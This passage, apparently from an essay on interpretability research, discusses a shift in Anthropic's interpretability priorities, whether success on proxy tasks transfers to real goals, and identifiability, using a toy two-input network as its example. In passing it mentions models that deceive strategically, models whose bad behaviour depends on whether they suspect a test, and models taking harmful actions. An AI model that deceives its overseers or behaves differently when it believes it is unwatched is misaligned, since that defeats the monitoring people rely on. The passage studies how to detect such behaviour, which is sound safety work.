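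Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team's main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because a complete account has proved difficult, but much of the reason is urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic also increasingly has to investigate why its models have taken harmful actions, and the answer often depends on what was happening inside them.

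So two leading teams have concluded that pursuing partial understanding is the better use of effort for now. Their conclusion isn't evidence that complete explanations are impossible, and Lindsey still lists the basic science of how models think and generalise among the team's priorities.

### When success on a proxy task transfers

A proxy task is useful only if success on it carries over to the real goal. Nanda and colleagues warn that it may not, giving the example of a lie detector that works only when the model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception altogether.

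Joshi and colleagues argue that this problem brings back the questions pragmatists hoped to set aside. They say that success on a proxy justifies confidence about the goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal, so that confidence requires a degree of identifiability.

For example, suppose an engineer wants to monitor the small network's output by reading only the hidden unit h1, and tests the monitor on inputs where x1 is larger than x2. h1 matches the output every time. This could be because h1 carries the output itself, or because it carries only the amount by which x1 exceeds x2. More inputs of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, but a single run on (1, 4) can, because h1 is 0 and the output is 3.

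Joshi and colleagues interpret the poor results of sparse probes on new data as a sign that several features worked on the training data, with nothing in that data to determine which would keep working. The same reasoning applies to the result for Sonnet 4.5. Before treating 8% as an estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, one has to rule out that subtracting the vector caused the bad behaviour by disturbing the model in some other way. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would be a useful check.

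The argument is right about what justifies confidence, but it doesn't show that practical work must wait for a theory of identifiability. Tests on varied data can eliminate rival explanations without a theorem, and Nanda and colleagues already recommend such tests. A theorem rests on assumptions about the data, and those assumptions may fail in the new setting too. Researchers also need to rule out only the rivals that matter to the goal.

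Joshi and colleagues accept this last point when they match tasks to the precision each requires. A classifier needs only the right variables, in any linear mixture. Steering may require only the group of dimensions that contains a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires finding the individual variable. In the small network, for example, a monitor can detect which input is larger from h1 and h2 or from their sum and difference, because either pair gives h1 − h2. But an engineer who wants to remove only the network's response to x1 being larger has to find h1 itself.
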